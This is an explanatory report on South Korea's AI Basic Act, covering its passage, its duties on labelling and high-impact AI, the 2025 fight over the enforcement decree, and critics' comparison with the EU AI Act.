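# The dispute over South Korea's AI Basic Act

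## How the AI Basic Act was passed and what it requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, whose full English title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (Act No. 20676), is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Only the European Union had adopted a comprehensive AI law before. A large part of the Act is industrial policy, which provides public support for data centres, training data, technical standards and start-ups. A smaller part places duties on companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, sound, images or video), AI for sensitive areas such as hiring and medicine, or the very largest models. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for both promoting the industry and enforcing the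 duties.

The dispute is about the Act's duties. Companies asked the government to postpone them and soften the penalties. Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that advises parliament and ministries on rights, objected that the Act protects people too little. Much of the argument is about a few short articles and what the ministry should write into the enforcement decree, the government regulation that supplies the thresholds, exceptions and procedures missing from the Act.

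### From the first bills to the vote

The commission had raised similar objections to an earlier bill. In November 2019 an independent lawmaker, Kim Kyung-jin, proposed a law to promote the AI industry through government plans and subsidies. The commission reviewed it in 2020 and asked parliament to add principles on human dignity and discrimination, as the reporter Park Cheol-eung wrote in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. It cited an Amazon recruiting tool that marked women down and American sentencing software that rated Black defendants as up to 77% more likely than others to commit violent crimes. It also warned about pornographic deepfakes, citing press reports that Korean female celebrities made up a quarter of the victims. Kim's bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

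The government's National AI Strategy of December 2019 called for a basic legal framework and an "allow first, regulate later" approach. The fullest account in English of what followed is Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, was himself involved. In 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU, and he later led the drafting of proposals to amend the Act. By his account, the ministry had one of its agencies draft a text, lawmakers then filed eleven bills, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved a merged version on 14 February 2023.

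That version drew opposition because the ministry wanted the law to state the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civil-society groups held a press conference against the bill in March 2023. The human rights commission then recommended to the Speaker that the principle be deleted and that the bill introduce a human rights impact assessment, a study of how an AI system could affect people's basic rights. It made the recommendation public in August. Park places the commission close to the activist groups, who wanted a law on the EU's model that banned some uses of AI outright. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next parliament removed the principle, as the commission had recommended, and added an impact assessment, but only as something companies should try to do.

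The new parliament started again with 19 separate bills by most accounts, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts 20. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), lists five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both together. The committee responsible for science and communications unanimously approved a merged bill on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). During the merger, "high-risk AI", the EU's term, became "high-impact AI", a term already used in a Canadian bill.

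A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament impeached him. The crisis came up when the Legislation and Judiciary Committee considered the bill on 17 December. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that Kim Yong-min, of the opposition Democratic Party, attacked the clause exempting defence and security AI "as defined by Presidential Decree", since a decree could exempt almost anything. He said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during martial law and asked whether the exemption could cover that. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that parliament could pass separate legislation on defence if it needed to. Park Jun-tae, of the ruling People Power Party, objected that the merged bill gave the science ministry a power to investigate companies that was not in the original bills. A culture ministry official asked, without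 success, for a duty to disclose lists of training data to help copyright holders. The committee's chairman proposed passing the bill first and fixing it later by amendment.

On 26 December 2024 the full Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, as Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reported. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, which left a year to prepare before it took effect.

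The bill passed by a lopsided vote in the middle of an impeachment, probably more because lawmakers had postponed their disagreements than because they had resolved them. Park argues that the ministry cared most about speed, and put promotion and regulation into one bill so that every camp had something to vote for. He says officials hinted informally that the duties were included to win support from activist groups and progressive lawmakers. Informal hints relayed by a critic are weak evidence, but the committee debate also suggests postponement, since the minister answered the objection about defence by promising later legislation.

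### Who and what the Act covers

Under Article 4, the Act applies to conduct in Korea or abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It therefore covers an American company that has Korean customers but no Korean office. The Act exempts AI developed or used solely for national defence or national security, and the decree specifies which systems qualify. It does not exempt ordinary policing, and it lists the use of biometric data in criminal investigations as one of its sensitive areas.

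Nearly everything else depends on three definitions in Article 2.

- An **AI business operator** is a company, organisation, individual or public body in the AI business. It either develops AI and provides it to others, or provides products or services using AI that a developer supplied. Most of the Act's duties fall on operators.
- A **user** is anyone who receives an AI product or service.
- An **affected person** is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects.

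Some cases are easy to classify. Shin & Kim classify Wrtn Technologies, which sells a writing service that runs on other companies' models, as an operator. They classify a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as a user, who has no duties under the Act.

Park works through a harder case, hiring. Suppose one firm develops software that screens job applicants, a start-up resells it, an employer buys it, and a woman applies to that employer for a job. The developer and the start-up are operators, and the applicant is an affected person. The employer's status was less clear. Many readers of the bill thought that using a developer's AI made the employer an operator with duties of its own. On a second reading, the employer is not an operator because it receives an AI product but does not provide one to anyone. The ministry later settled on this reading, which makes the employer a user, a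 party the Act protects.

The choice matters because the operative articles mostly protect users. The developer must tell the employer that the software runs on AI, which the employer presumably already knows, but no article requires anyone to tell the applicant. The Act does include a general statement that affected persons should receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria behind an AI decision, as the lawyer Sun Gyoo Kang notes in an early guide for businesses. But Park finds only one specific provision directed at affected persons, the impact assessment. His description of whom the articles name follows from the text. He also suspects, though this is a guess, that the ministry's past as a telecoms regulator contributed to the confusion, since it makes sense to protect subscribers from a network operator, whereas an employer buying software can protect itself by contract.

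High-impact AI, the category with the heaviest duties, has a two-part definition in Article 2(4). The system must have the potential to affect human life, safety or basic rights significantly, and its use must fall in a listed area. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives these areas:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
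- systems for providing and using health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service or the charge for it
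- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The decree can add other areas. A system must meet both parts of the test to be high-impact, so a program that drafts a power company's newsletter does not qualify merely because the company supplies energy. However, the definition gives no measure of "significant", so it is unclear whether much of the software used in hospitals, banks and town halls qualifies. The Act does not ban any use of AI outright, and the most it does to a dangerous application is classify it as high-impact.

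### The duties in Articles 31 to 36

**Notice and labelling (Article 31).** This article imposes three separate obligations, and the differences between them determine who can face an immediate fine. Under paragraph 1, an operator offering a product or service that runs on high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. Under paragraph 2, an operator providing generative AI must mark the output as AI-generated. Under paragraph 3, an operator providing sound, images or video that people would struggle to tell from the real thing must disclose their origin in a way users can clearly recognise. Artistic works may carry the disclosure in a form that does not spoil them.

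Park regards the overlap between the second and third paragraphs as a drafting error. His more serious complaint is about deepfakes. Kang links the labelling rules to alarm over deepfake sex crimes in 2024, citing a September press report that police had apprehended 387 people that year, four-fifths of them teenagers. Those teenagers are users, but the Act binds the company whose tool they used and leaves people who make and spread the videos to other laws.

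**Safety of high-performance AI (Article 32).** Some duties apply to systems trained with more computation than a threshold set in the decree, whatever their purpose. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Park traces the article partly to SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

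Article 33 requires operators to review whether an AI system is high-impact before providing it or a product that uses it. An operator that is in doubt may ask the ministry to confirm, and the ministry may consult a committee of specialists. The ministry may also publish guidelines with examples. Because the article doesn't require operators to ask, one that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact can continue until someone notices the mistake.

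**Measures for high-impact AI (Article 34).** This is the core of the regulatory part. An operator that provides high-impact AI must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline
- draw up and run a plan for protecting users
- put people in charge of managing and overseeing the system
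- keep documents that prove all this

The national AI committee, a presidential body, can add measures. An operator that has already taken steps that the decree defines as equivalent counts as having complied, so a firm in a regulated sector does not have to do the work twice.

These requirements cover plans and records. Article 34 sets no standard of accuracy or fairness that the system itself has to meet, and it applies the same list of requirements to very different systems. Park observes that a rejected borrower needs to know the criteria for the decision, while for a water plant the useful explanation is test protocols and incident logs. He would also assign human oversight differently. In hiring, a person at the employer would approve each decision, while for a safety system the developer would monitor it and step in during an emergency.

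**Impact assessment (Article 35).** Operators "shall endeavor" to assess the effect of high-impact AI on people's basic rights before they provide it. The version now in force also requires assessments to reflect the characteristics of groups vulnerable to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets "shall endeavor" as making the assessment voluntary, but notes that public bodies must give priority to assessed products. Companies that hope to sell to the state therefore have much more reason to comply than those that sell only to private employers.

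Under Article 36, a foreign operator with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a representative there once it passes thresholds set in the decree, such as those for user numbers or sales. The representative submits the safety results under Article 32, applies for confirmation of high-impact status and supports the measures under Article 34. If the representative breaks the Act in any of these tasks, the breach counts as the operator's own.

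### Investigations, orders and fines

Article 40 lets the ministry conduct fact-finding investigations, the power that Park Jun-tae objected to in committee. The ministry can open one when it discovers or suspects a breach, or when it receives a report or complaint. It can demand data, enter business premises and examine books and documents. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

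Article 43 sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars. The ministry imposes these administrative fines without a criminal trial. The Act's criminal provisions are separate, in Article 42, according to the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Article 43 allows fines for only three breaches: failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order made under Article 40. A company that breaches any other duty can be fined only if it then disobeys such an order.

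| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI (Art. 31(1)) | Fine at once |
| No domestic representative where one is required (Art. 36) | Fine at once |
| AI output without a label or disclosure (Art. 31(2) and (3)) | Investigation and order; fine only if the company disobeys |
| Safety duties for high-performance AI not met (Art. 32) | Investigation and order; fine only if the company disobeys |
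| Measures for high-impact AI not taken (Art. 34) | Investigation and order; fine only if the company disobeys |
| No check for high impact (Art. 33), or no impact assessment (Art. 35) | Not among the breaches listed for investigation or for fines |

The penalties are a little odd, because a firm that fails to disclose that its chatbot is an AI can be fined immediately, while one that sells a hiring system with no risk management or human oversight gets an order first. The fine hardly matters to a large company in either case. An order to stop could cost it far more, because it may have to withdraw a product while fixing it. This helps to explain why companies worried about the investigation power as well as the penalties. The ministry later promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

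### What the Act left to the enforcement decree

Parliament settled the categories and left most of the boundaries to the government. The decree had to fix:

- which defence and security systems are exempt (Article 4)
- whether further areas count as high-impact (Article 2)
- what form notices and labels take, and who is excused from them (Article 31)
- how much training computation triggers the safety duties (Article 32)
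- how the ministry confirms that a system is high-impact (Article 33)
- how operators carry out the measures for high-impact AI, and what counts as equivalent (Article 34)
- what an impact assessment contains (Article 35)
- how large a foreign firm must be before it needs a representative (Article 36)

Ministry notices and guidelines would fill in the details. Some of these points are procedural, but others determine whether a duty applies to anyone. Article 32, for example, would bind no company if the computation threshold were set high enough.

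The Act's largest gap is in how it divides duties among companies in the supply chain. This gap is not on the list because the Act does not mark it as one. Andrew Eichen, in an analysis for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "scant detail" in the statute on which companies each requirement applies to. Article 2 distinguishes operators that develop AI from operators that build on it or pass it on, but the articles on duties address them all as one group. As the statute is written, the firm that built the hiring software and the start-up that resold it unchanged owed the same risk plan, explanations and human oversight, and the ministry had to divide the work between them.

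## Industry's push for delay and the drafting of the enforcement decree, 2025

The Act left so many boundaries to the decree that companies had a year to influence them. They also asked for more time. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported on a hearing on AI that parliament's science committee held on 25 February 2025. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, wanted the promotional parts of the Act to start on time and the duties to follow in stages after a grace period of two to three years. He argued that Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that beginning with the regulation could burden the whole industry.

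In April a group of lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, the largest party in parliament, proposed a delay of that length. According to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), the bill would have postponed Articles 31 to 35, which set duties on labelling, high-performance AI and high-impact AI, for three years, to January 2029. It would have left Article 36, on representatives of foreign companies, unchanged. Hwang feared that Korea would lose its chance to become a leading AI power if it regulated too early. Parliament did not pass the bill in time, and the articles took effect on schedule.

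The ministry had aimed to finish the decree by the end of June 2025 but missed that date (Seungmin Helen Lee, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). By the time it presented a draft, on 8 September, the country had a new president, Lee Jae-myung, and the ministry had a new minister, Bae Kyung-hoon. An official told Asia Business Daily that more than 80 outside experts had worked on the draft and that the ministry had collected opinions at 74 meetings (*AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). He promised to keep regulation to the "minimum necessary". Drafts of two ministry notices and five guidelines followed on 17 September.

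Formal public comment on a revised draft ran from 12 November to 22 December. Two days later, the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree without major amendments and rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Given the short gap, the ministry had probably decided the main points before the comment period closed. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*), and it took effect with the Act the next day.

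Some of the most detailed objections came from abroad. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Oracle and Salesforce, and lists no Korean company among its members. It filed *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025) on the September drafts and *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025) on the November draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade association for technology companies, showed particular concern for American developers in its comments on the September draft. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank and does not represent members. Its researchers Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, praised the Act's industrial policy but thought the Act's regulation would undermine that policy.

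### Which systems are high-impact

The complaint that "high-impact AI" is too vague came from lawyers and researchers as well as companies. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor who heads the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, raised it at the February hearing. Jung Joon-hwa, a legislative researcher, said in Bizhankook's *The Reasons Behind Growing Criticism of the "Ambiguous" AI Framework Act* that nobody could draw a clear and consistent answer from the statute alone. The same article reports that OpenAI, Google and BSA asked the ministry about the term in separate meetings.

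In response, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the factors for deciding whether an AI system is high-impact: the area of use, the effect of the risks on basic rights, their severity and frequency, and the features of the field. When an operator asks for confirmation, the ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can extend the period once by another 30. Under the September draft, an operator that disagreed could ask again within ten days. The ministry then had to consult its expert committee, which only advises, and answer within a further 30 days.

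The criteria give a company topics to discuss with the ministry, but they don't specify how severe or frequent a risk has to be. A start-up selling software that ranks job applicants could read them all and still not know whether its product qualifies as high-impact. The procedure probably helps more because it produces an answer, but the company may have to wait two or three months for it. CCIA asked for a faster reply, perhaps within 15 days, for clearly harmless systems, or else protection from liability for a company that reasonably judged its system not to be high-impact and launched it while waiting. The ministry's summary of the November draft includes neither. In it, the ministry promises guidelines worked out with the ministries for each sector, and treats compliance with certain other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, as compliance with this one.

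The ministry's decree requires operators of high-impact AI to publish the main points of their risk management plan, explanation plan and user protection measures, with the name and contact details of the person in charge. CCIA objected that the Act contained no such requirement and that publication could expose sensitive internal processes, but the ministry kept the requirement. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the final decree requires operators to post the information at their premises or on their website and to keep the underlying documents for five years, but allows them to leave out trade secrets.

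Kim and Omaar's more basic objection was that Articles 33 to 35 produce self-assessments and reports without making any system perform better. They proposed that each ministry set measurable results for AI in its own field and that Korea's national standards institute design the tests. This seems a better criticism than the complaint about vagueness, because even a clear definition of high-impact AI would lead only to plans and records. But a decree could not fix this problem because the Act itself prescribes the plans, and Kim and Omaar addressed their proposal to parliament.

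### Developers, deployers and labels

CCIA and Korean start-ups objected to the Act's failure to divide duties along the supply chain. Both distinguished the developer of an AI system from the deployer, the operator that builds on it or passes it on. CCIA wanted deployers to bear most duties because they decide where and how a system runs. It wanted developers to be required to make reasonable efforts to supply technical information.

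The ministry's draft decree addressed this by easing deployers' obligations. If a developer had carried out all or part of the first three measures in Article 34 (risk management, explanation and user protection), a deployer that took over the system without significantly changing its functions would count as having carried them out too. The start-up that resells hiring software unchanged would not have to repeat the developer's work.

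BSA asked the ministry to delete this clause. It said that deployers almost always configure a system or fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), and that the draft did not make clear whether this counts as a significant change. BSA also argued that the clause excused deployers from too much, because Article 34 also requires human oversight and record-keeping, and a developer cannot supervise a system for a company whose customers it has never dealt with. BSA's members sell AI to other businesses, so they had an interest in keeping duties with their customers. But BSA was right about the wording. The draft let a deployer count as fully compliant after the developer had done only part of the work, even though the ministry's own draft guidelines gave deployers tasks that depend on the conditions in which a system is actually used. The ministry announced no major change to the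 draft after BSA objected.

Labelling raised the same question of who should have the duty. At an April meeting with the ministry, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, a start-up representative gave the example of a company that makes AI video-editing software. The company tells a film producer that the software uses AI, but the producer has no duty to tell the audience. If the producer removes the watermark, the company could still be liable. Start-ups wanted the company closest to the final audience to have the duty, and BSA later asked the ministry to place it on those who publish the content.

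They did not get this. The September guidelines placed the duty on the operator that ultimately supplies the AI product to users. BSA welcomed this because it spared developers whose models other companies build into their products. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the final guidelines apply the duty to deployers and not to users. On that reading, the film producer is a user of the software and still has no duty to the audience under the Act.

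Companies also complained about the form of the labels. The September draft let operators choose between a mark that people can perceive and one that only a machine can read, such as metadata in an image file. The November draft kept the choice, but required operators using a machine-readable mark to also tell people at least once, such as in text or speech, that AI had generated the output. BSA called this redundant. It asked how "at least once" would apply to a long interactive session, and warned that people would start to ignore the notices. The ministry's addition is understandable, however, because ordinary viewers cannot perceive a machine-readable mark.

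According to Shin & Kim, the final decree allows either kind of mark on ordinary output but requires deepfakes to carry a label that users can clearly recognise. Their summary does not mention the extra notice, but the notice probably survived, since the ministry said it had made no major amendments. Operators are exempt if the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name or on-screen text, or if they use AI only for internal business. Chambers adds that the final guidelines allow more flexible labelling for output that stays inside a service than for output people download or share.

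BSA also wanted an exemption for small edits, such as a photographer using AI to blur a number plate or a journalist using it to caption a press conference. The EU AI Act exempts standard editing of this kind. Shin & Kim do not list such edits among the exceptions, although the draft allowed the ministry to add exceptions later by notice.

Kim and Omaar would have removed compulsory labels. They argued that watermarks are fragile and don't prevent the harms that worry politicians, so they may give people a false sense of safety. They preferred voluntary standards for recording where content came from, and specific rules on harms such as online harassment. Fragility matters most with people who intend to deceive, because they will remove the mark, and less with ordinary users of an honest service. The labelling duty is in the Act itself, so the ministry could shape it by decree but not drop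 it.

### Complaints and investigations

Because a complaint alone can start a fact-finding investigation, companies at the February hearing feared false reports from competitors. The ministry answered that it would use the power as little as possible, and at the April meeting it offered to write exceptions into the decree. Start-ups remained worried. One representative said that responding to a malicious complaint could destroy a company with no legal team, and another said that without criteria, officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked.

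The draft decree lets the ministry decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence of the breach or if the complaint has an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing officials. At a briefing reported in Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, the ministry said it had based these tests on existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions.

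The exception for existing evidence does little for an innocent company, since it applies when the ministry can already prove its case. Only the exception for improper complaints addresses what start-ups feared, and it requires officials to judge a complainant's motives, perhaps before they know whether the complaint is true. A competitor's complaint can also be correct even if the motive is selfish. BSA made a more useful proposal, that the ministry should need reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred and a court's permission to inspect premises. Kim and Omaar asked the ministry to request only the data needed to check compliance. The November draft, as BSA and the ministry describe it, contains the exceptions but not these safeguards.

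### When a foreign company needs a representative

Under the final decree, a foreign operator needs a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about 670 million US dollars) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about 6.7 million dollars) from AI services in the previous year
- more than 1 million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year
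- a fine from the ministry for disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach

BSA asked the ministry to count only revenue from Korean users, since otherwise a large foreign company would need a representative even if it had very few customers in Korea. Kim and Omaar objected to having the thresholds at all, arguing that they subject companies to closer oversight because of their size and nationality instead of the risk of their products. The ministry kept the revenue thresholds, which it defended as consistent with Korea's existing laws on communications networks and personal information.

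The final decree narrowed the last condition. The November draft covered any foreign operator that had received a request for data after an incident involving its AI service. The final version covers only an operator that the ministry has already fined for disobeying an order, as Chambers notes. Hardly any company can meet that condition while the ministry suspends fines.

### Small companies and the Startup Alliance survey

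Small companies also said they had nobody to read the rules. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes an employee who handled policy alone at an AI start-up and had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to work through. He thought his company was in a better position than many others because they had no one on the task.

Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports start-ups, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025. Two per cent said they were preparing a plan for the Act, 48.5% did not know its details and were unprepared, and 48.5% knew about the Act but were not responding adequately. Those percentages correspond to 2, 49 and 49 companies, which leaves one unaccounted for. The widely repeated figure of 98% unready, which Seungmin Helen Lee also gives, covers every company except the two preparing a plan.

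The survey is decent evidence that few start-ups had prepared. Startup Alliance had an interest in the result, and neither published account explains how it chose the companies, so worried firms may well have been more likely to answer. But if most of the sector had been ready, only a very skewed sample would have produced the 2% figure.

The survey is weaker evidence that the duties are too heavy. The companies reported how far they had prepared, not what compliance would cost, and the published answers do not separate sellers of high-impact AI from companies that owe users little more than a notice and a label. Even a diligent company would have struggled to have a finished plan in December, because the decree was not yet final and the ministry published the final guidelines only the day before the Act took effect. Nearly half the companies did not know what the Act required, so the survey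 supports giving them better advice at least as much as it supports delay.

The ministry promised a support desk, consulting on companies' obligations, and funds towards the cost of verification, certification and impact assessments. Some start-ups hesitated to use the desk because they would have to give the government internal and technical information. Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance was also concerned that companies had begun to treat their own technology as high-impact from the start and to develop it more cautiously. That caution may be what the Act intends for a start-up selling hiring software, but it is unnecessary for one that wrongly guesses it is covered.

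### Why the ministry suspended fines and kept the duties

Proposals for delay varied. Kim and Omaar wanted a period of warnings before any fines. CCIA asked for a moratorium on enforcement of at least six months, and preferably a year. BSA wanted the government to postpone Articles 31 to 36 themselves. It pointed out that the European Commission had just proposed delaying the EU's rules on high-risk AI, and said Korea should take the chance to align its law with international practice. This was a fair argument for postponing the duties on high-impact AI, but a weaker one for postponing the other duties, including labeling.

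The ministry chose to suspend fines for at least a year, which BSA explained is not the same as postponing the duties. Under Hwang's bill, a company selling hiring software without a risk management plan would not have breached Article 34 until 2029. With only the fines suspended, the company is in breach from 22 January 2026. It must cooperate if the ministry investigates and obey any order that follows, and its reputation may suffer even if it is never fined. BSA's strongest argument for postponement was that companies would have less than a month between the end of public comment and the start of the duties, a problem the ministry's own delays had helped to create.

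The ministry said it wanted to limit confusion and give companies time to prepare, and an official said the Act was "not a regulation intended to punish". It probably also chose a grace period because only parliament could change the starting date set in the Act, while the ministry could decide by itself how to use its power to fine. Seungmin Helen Lee attributes the grace period to companies' requests for more time and to the EU's own delays, so BSA's comparison with Europe may have had some effect after all. Keeping the duties in force also let the ministry learn from companies' experience of them before revising the rules.

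According to BSA, the ministry said in September that its plan would have practically the same effect as suspending the regulation. That was an exaggeration at the time, because the ministry also said it could still investigate companies and issue corrective orders during the grace period. By January 2026 it had moved closer to what BSA wanted. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry extended the grace period to investigations and would open one only in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Chambers describes the exception as covering fines too, so a company whose AI contributed to a death might be fined even in the first year.

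## The complaint that the Act is too weak, and how it compares with the EU AI Act

Civil-society groups asked the ministry for stricter rules in 2025, while companies asked for more time. In a joint submission that spring, the groups called for a wider definition of high-impact AI and more safeguards, and asked that people they had recommended help draft the decree, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). The most persistent were the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network (formerly Jinbonet), the progressive lawyers' association Minbyun, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. By November, civil-society groups were calling the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", according to Sangeun Lee's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025). Industry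 replied that regulation would harm Korea's competitiveness.

The human rights commission mostly agreed with the groups. In September it asked parliament to be cautious about a bill to suspend the duties (MLex, *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law*). On 21 December, a day before public comment closed, it published eight objections to the draft decree. More than a dozen organisations endorsed all eight in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025).

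Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025) that the September draft favored industrial promotion so heavily that the law's regulatory functions became "largely symbolic".

### Banned uses, the high-impact list and defence

Most of these critics measure the Act against the EU AI Act, which sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans the top level. Kim Ki-tae and Shin Young-kyu (2025), in *유럽연합 인공지능법이 한국 사회보장에 주는 함의*, give social scoring as an example of that level. The EU also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Korean Act bans nothing, so the objection is accurate, but it is less clear how much difference a list of bans would have made.

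In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an 'AI-Based Society'* (2026), Chang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, described a justice ministry plan for an airport system that would recognise passengers' faces and track "abnormal" behaviour. Campaigners stopped the project, but by then its contractors had trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police would probably not have covered this system, because it applies only to publicly accessible spaces, and the law's recitals exclude border control areas from that category. The case is stronger evidence for reviewing public systems before they are built than for copying the EU's list of bans.

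The human rights commission wanted the decree to at least classify uses that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition, as high-impact AI, a more modest step than banning them. The ministry could have done this, but it added no areas to the high-impact list. Min's description of the list as "effectively frozen" is fair.

The ministry then narrowed the category in practice. Park reports that its final guideline counts hiring, electricity supply and drinking water supply as high-impact only when they are fully automated, and health care only where medical staff cannot actively intervene. The ministry defended this by saying that hardly any current use qualifies apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above (cars that need no human driver within set conditions), and that the rules are meant for future risks. In saying so, it conceded most of what the critics say about the present.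 Its defence also weakens the companies' year-long complaint that the same duties are a heavy burden. The guideline does not bind the courts, so a judge could still read Article 2 more broadly.

Korea is not unusual in exempting defence AI, since the EU also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The human rights commission objected that the draft decree let the head of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the police commissioner designate exempt systems themselves. It wanted the national AI committee to deliberate on each exclusion. The police commissioner's power looks like the real problem, because the police could take an ordinary policing system out of the Act by designating it as national security AI.

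### An employer rejects an applicant

The objections about users and affected persons are easiest to judge through an example. An employer in Seoul buys a tool that scores job applicants and rejects a woman who receives a low score.

Under the ministry's guideline, the developer's duties depend on whether a person takes part in the decision. If a recruiter looks at the score and approves the rejection, the tool is probably not high-impact, and the developer owes none of the measures in Article 34. If the software rejects the applicant with no human involved, the developer must manage risks, plan explanations and arrange human oversight. The developer's duties to protect users and give advance notice are owed to the employer, because the employer is the "user". The employer has no specific duties to the applicant under the Act.

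The ministry tried to soften this in its guideline on operators' duties. Where the user is not the person the AI affects, the guideline recommends that the developer design its user protection with affected persons in mind and collect their opinions every quarter or half-year. Park points out that the statute gives no basis for the recommendation and that developers rarely have contact with such people. For example, a software firm cannot easily survey applicants when only its customers know their names.

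Chang gave a real example of the result in Kim Seong-yi's interview *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026). When someone asked a public body why it had rejected an applicant, it answered only that it had bought the hiring program from another company and that the applicant had received a B. Chang says a patient whom an AI tool misdiagnoses likewise cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital, because the ministry's rules place responsibility on the company that supplied the tool.

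The applicant's best protection is in a different law, the Personal Information Protection Act. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of that Act has let people refuse a decision made by fully automated processing of their personal data, or demand an explanation of it, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The law firm Hwawoo (2024), in *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고*, adds that the privacy regulator's draft standards also covered requests for review. These rights bind the organisation that makes the decision, here the employer, whereas the AI Basic Act does not. The right to refuse has exceptions, for example where the person consented to the processing.

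But this law also applies only to fully automated decisions. A single recruiter who approves the software's ranking can therefore take the applicant outside both laws, which is the largest gap the example exposes. She may also struggle to find out whether the recruiter exercised any judgment.

In the EU, the developer is a "provider" and the employer, which uses the AI in its own work, is a "deployer". (In the Korean drafting debate, "deployer" meant a company that passes AI on.) AI that filters or evaluates job applicants is high-risk under the EU law even if a person makes the final decision. The provider must manage risks, govern its training data, document the system, make human oversight possible and monitor performance after the sale (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign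 competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs. It must also tell the applicant that it is using the tool on her and, if she asks, explain the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. She can also complain to a public authority.

The EU version has gaps too. A private employer usually does not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers. The high-risk duties have also not started, so in December 2026 an applicant in Paris depends largely on data protection law, much like the applicant in Seoul. The European right concerning automated decisions has the same weakness as the Korean one. Chang says that any human involvement could defeat it, an issue that came up when Uber and Ola drivers sued over algorithmic scores and work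 allocation. The EU later dropped the word "fully" from its rules for platform work. One European protection already applies. On the European Commission's reading, employers have been banned since February 2025 from using a tool that reads applicants' emotions from a video interview.

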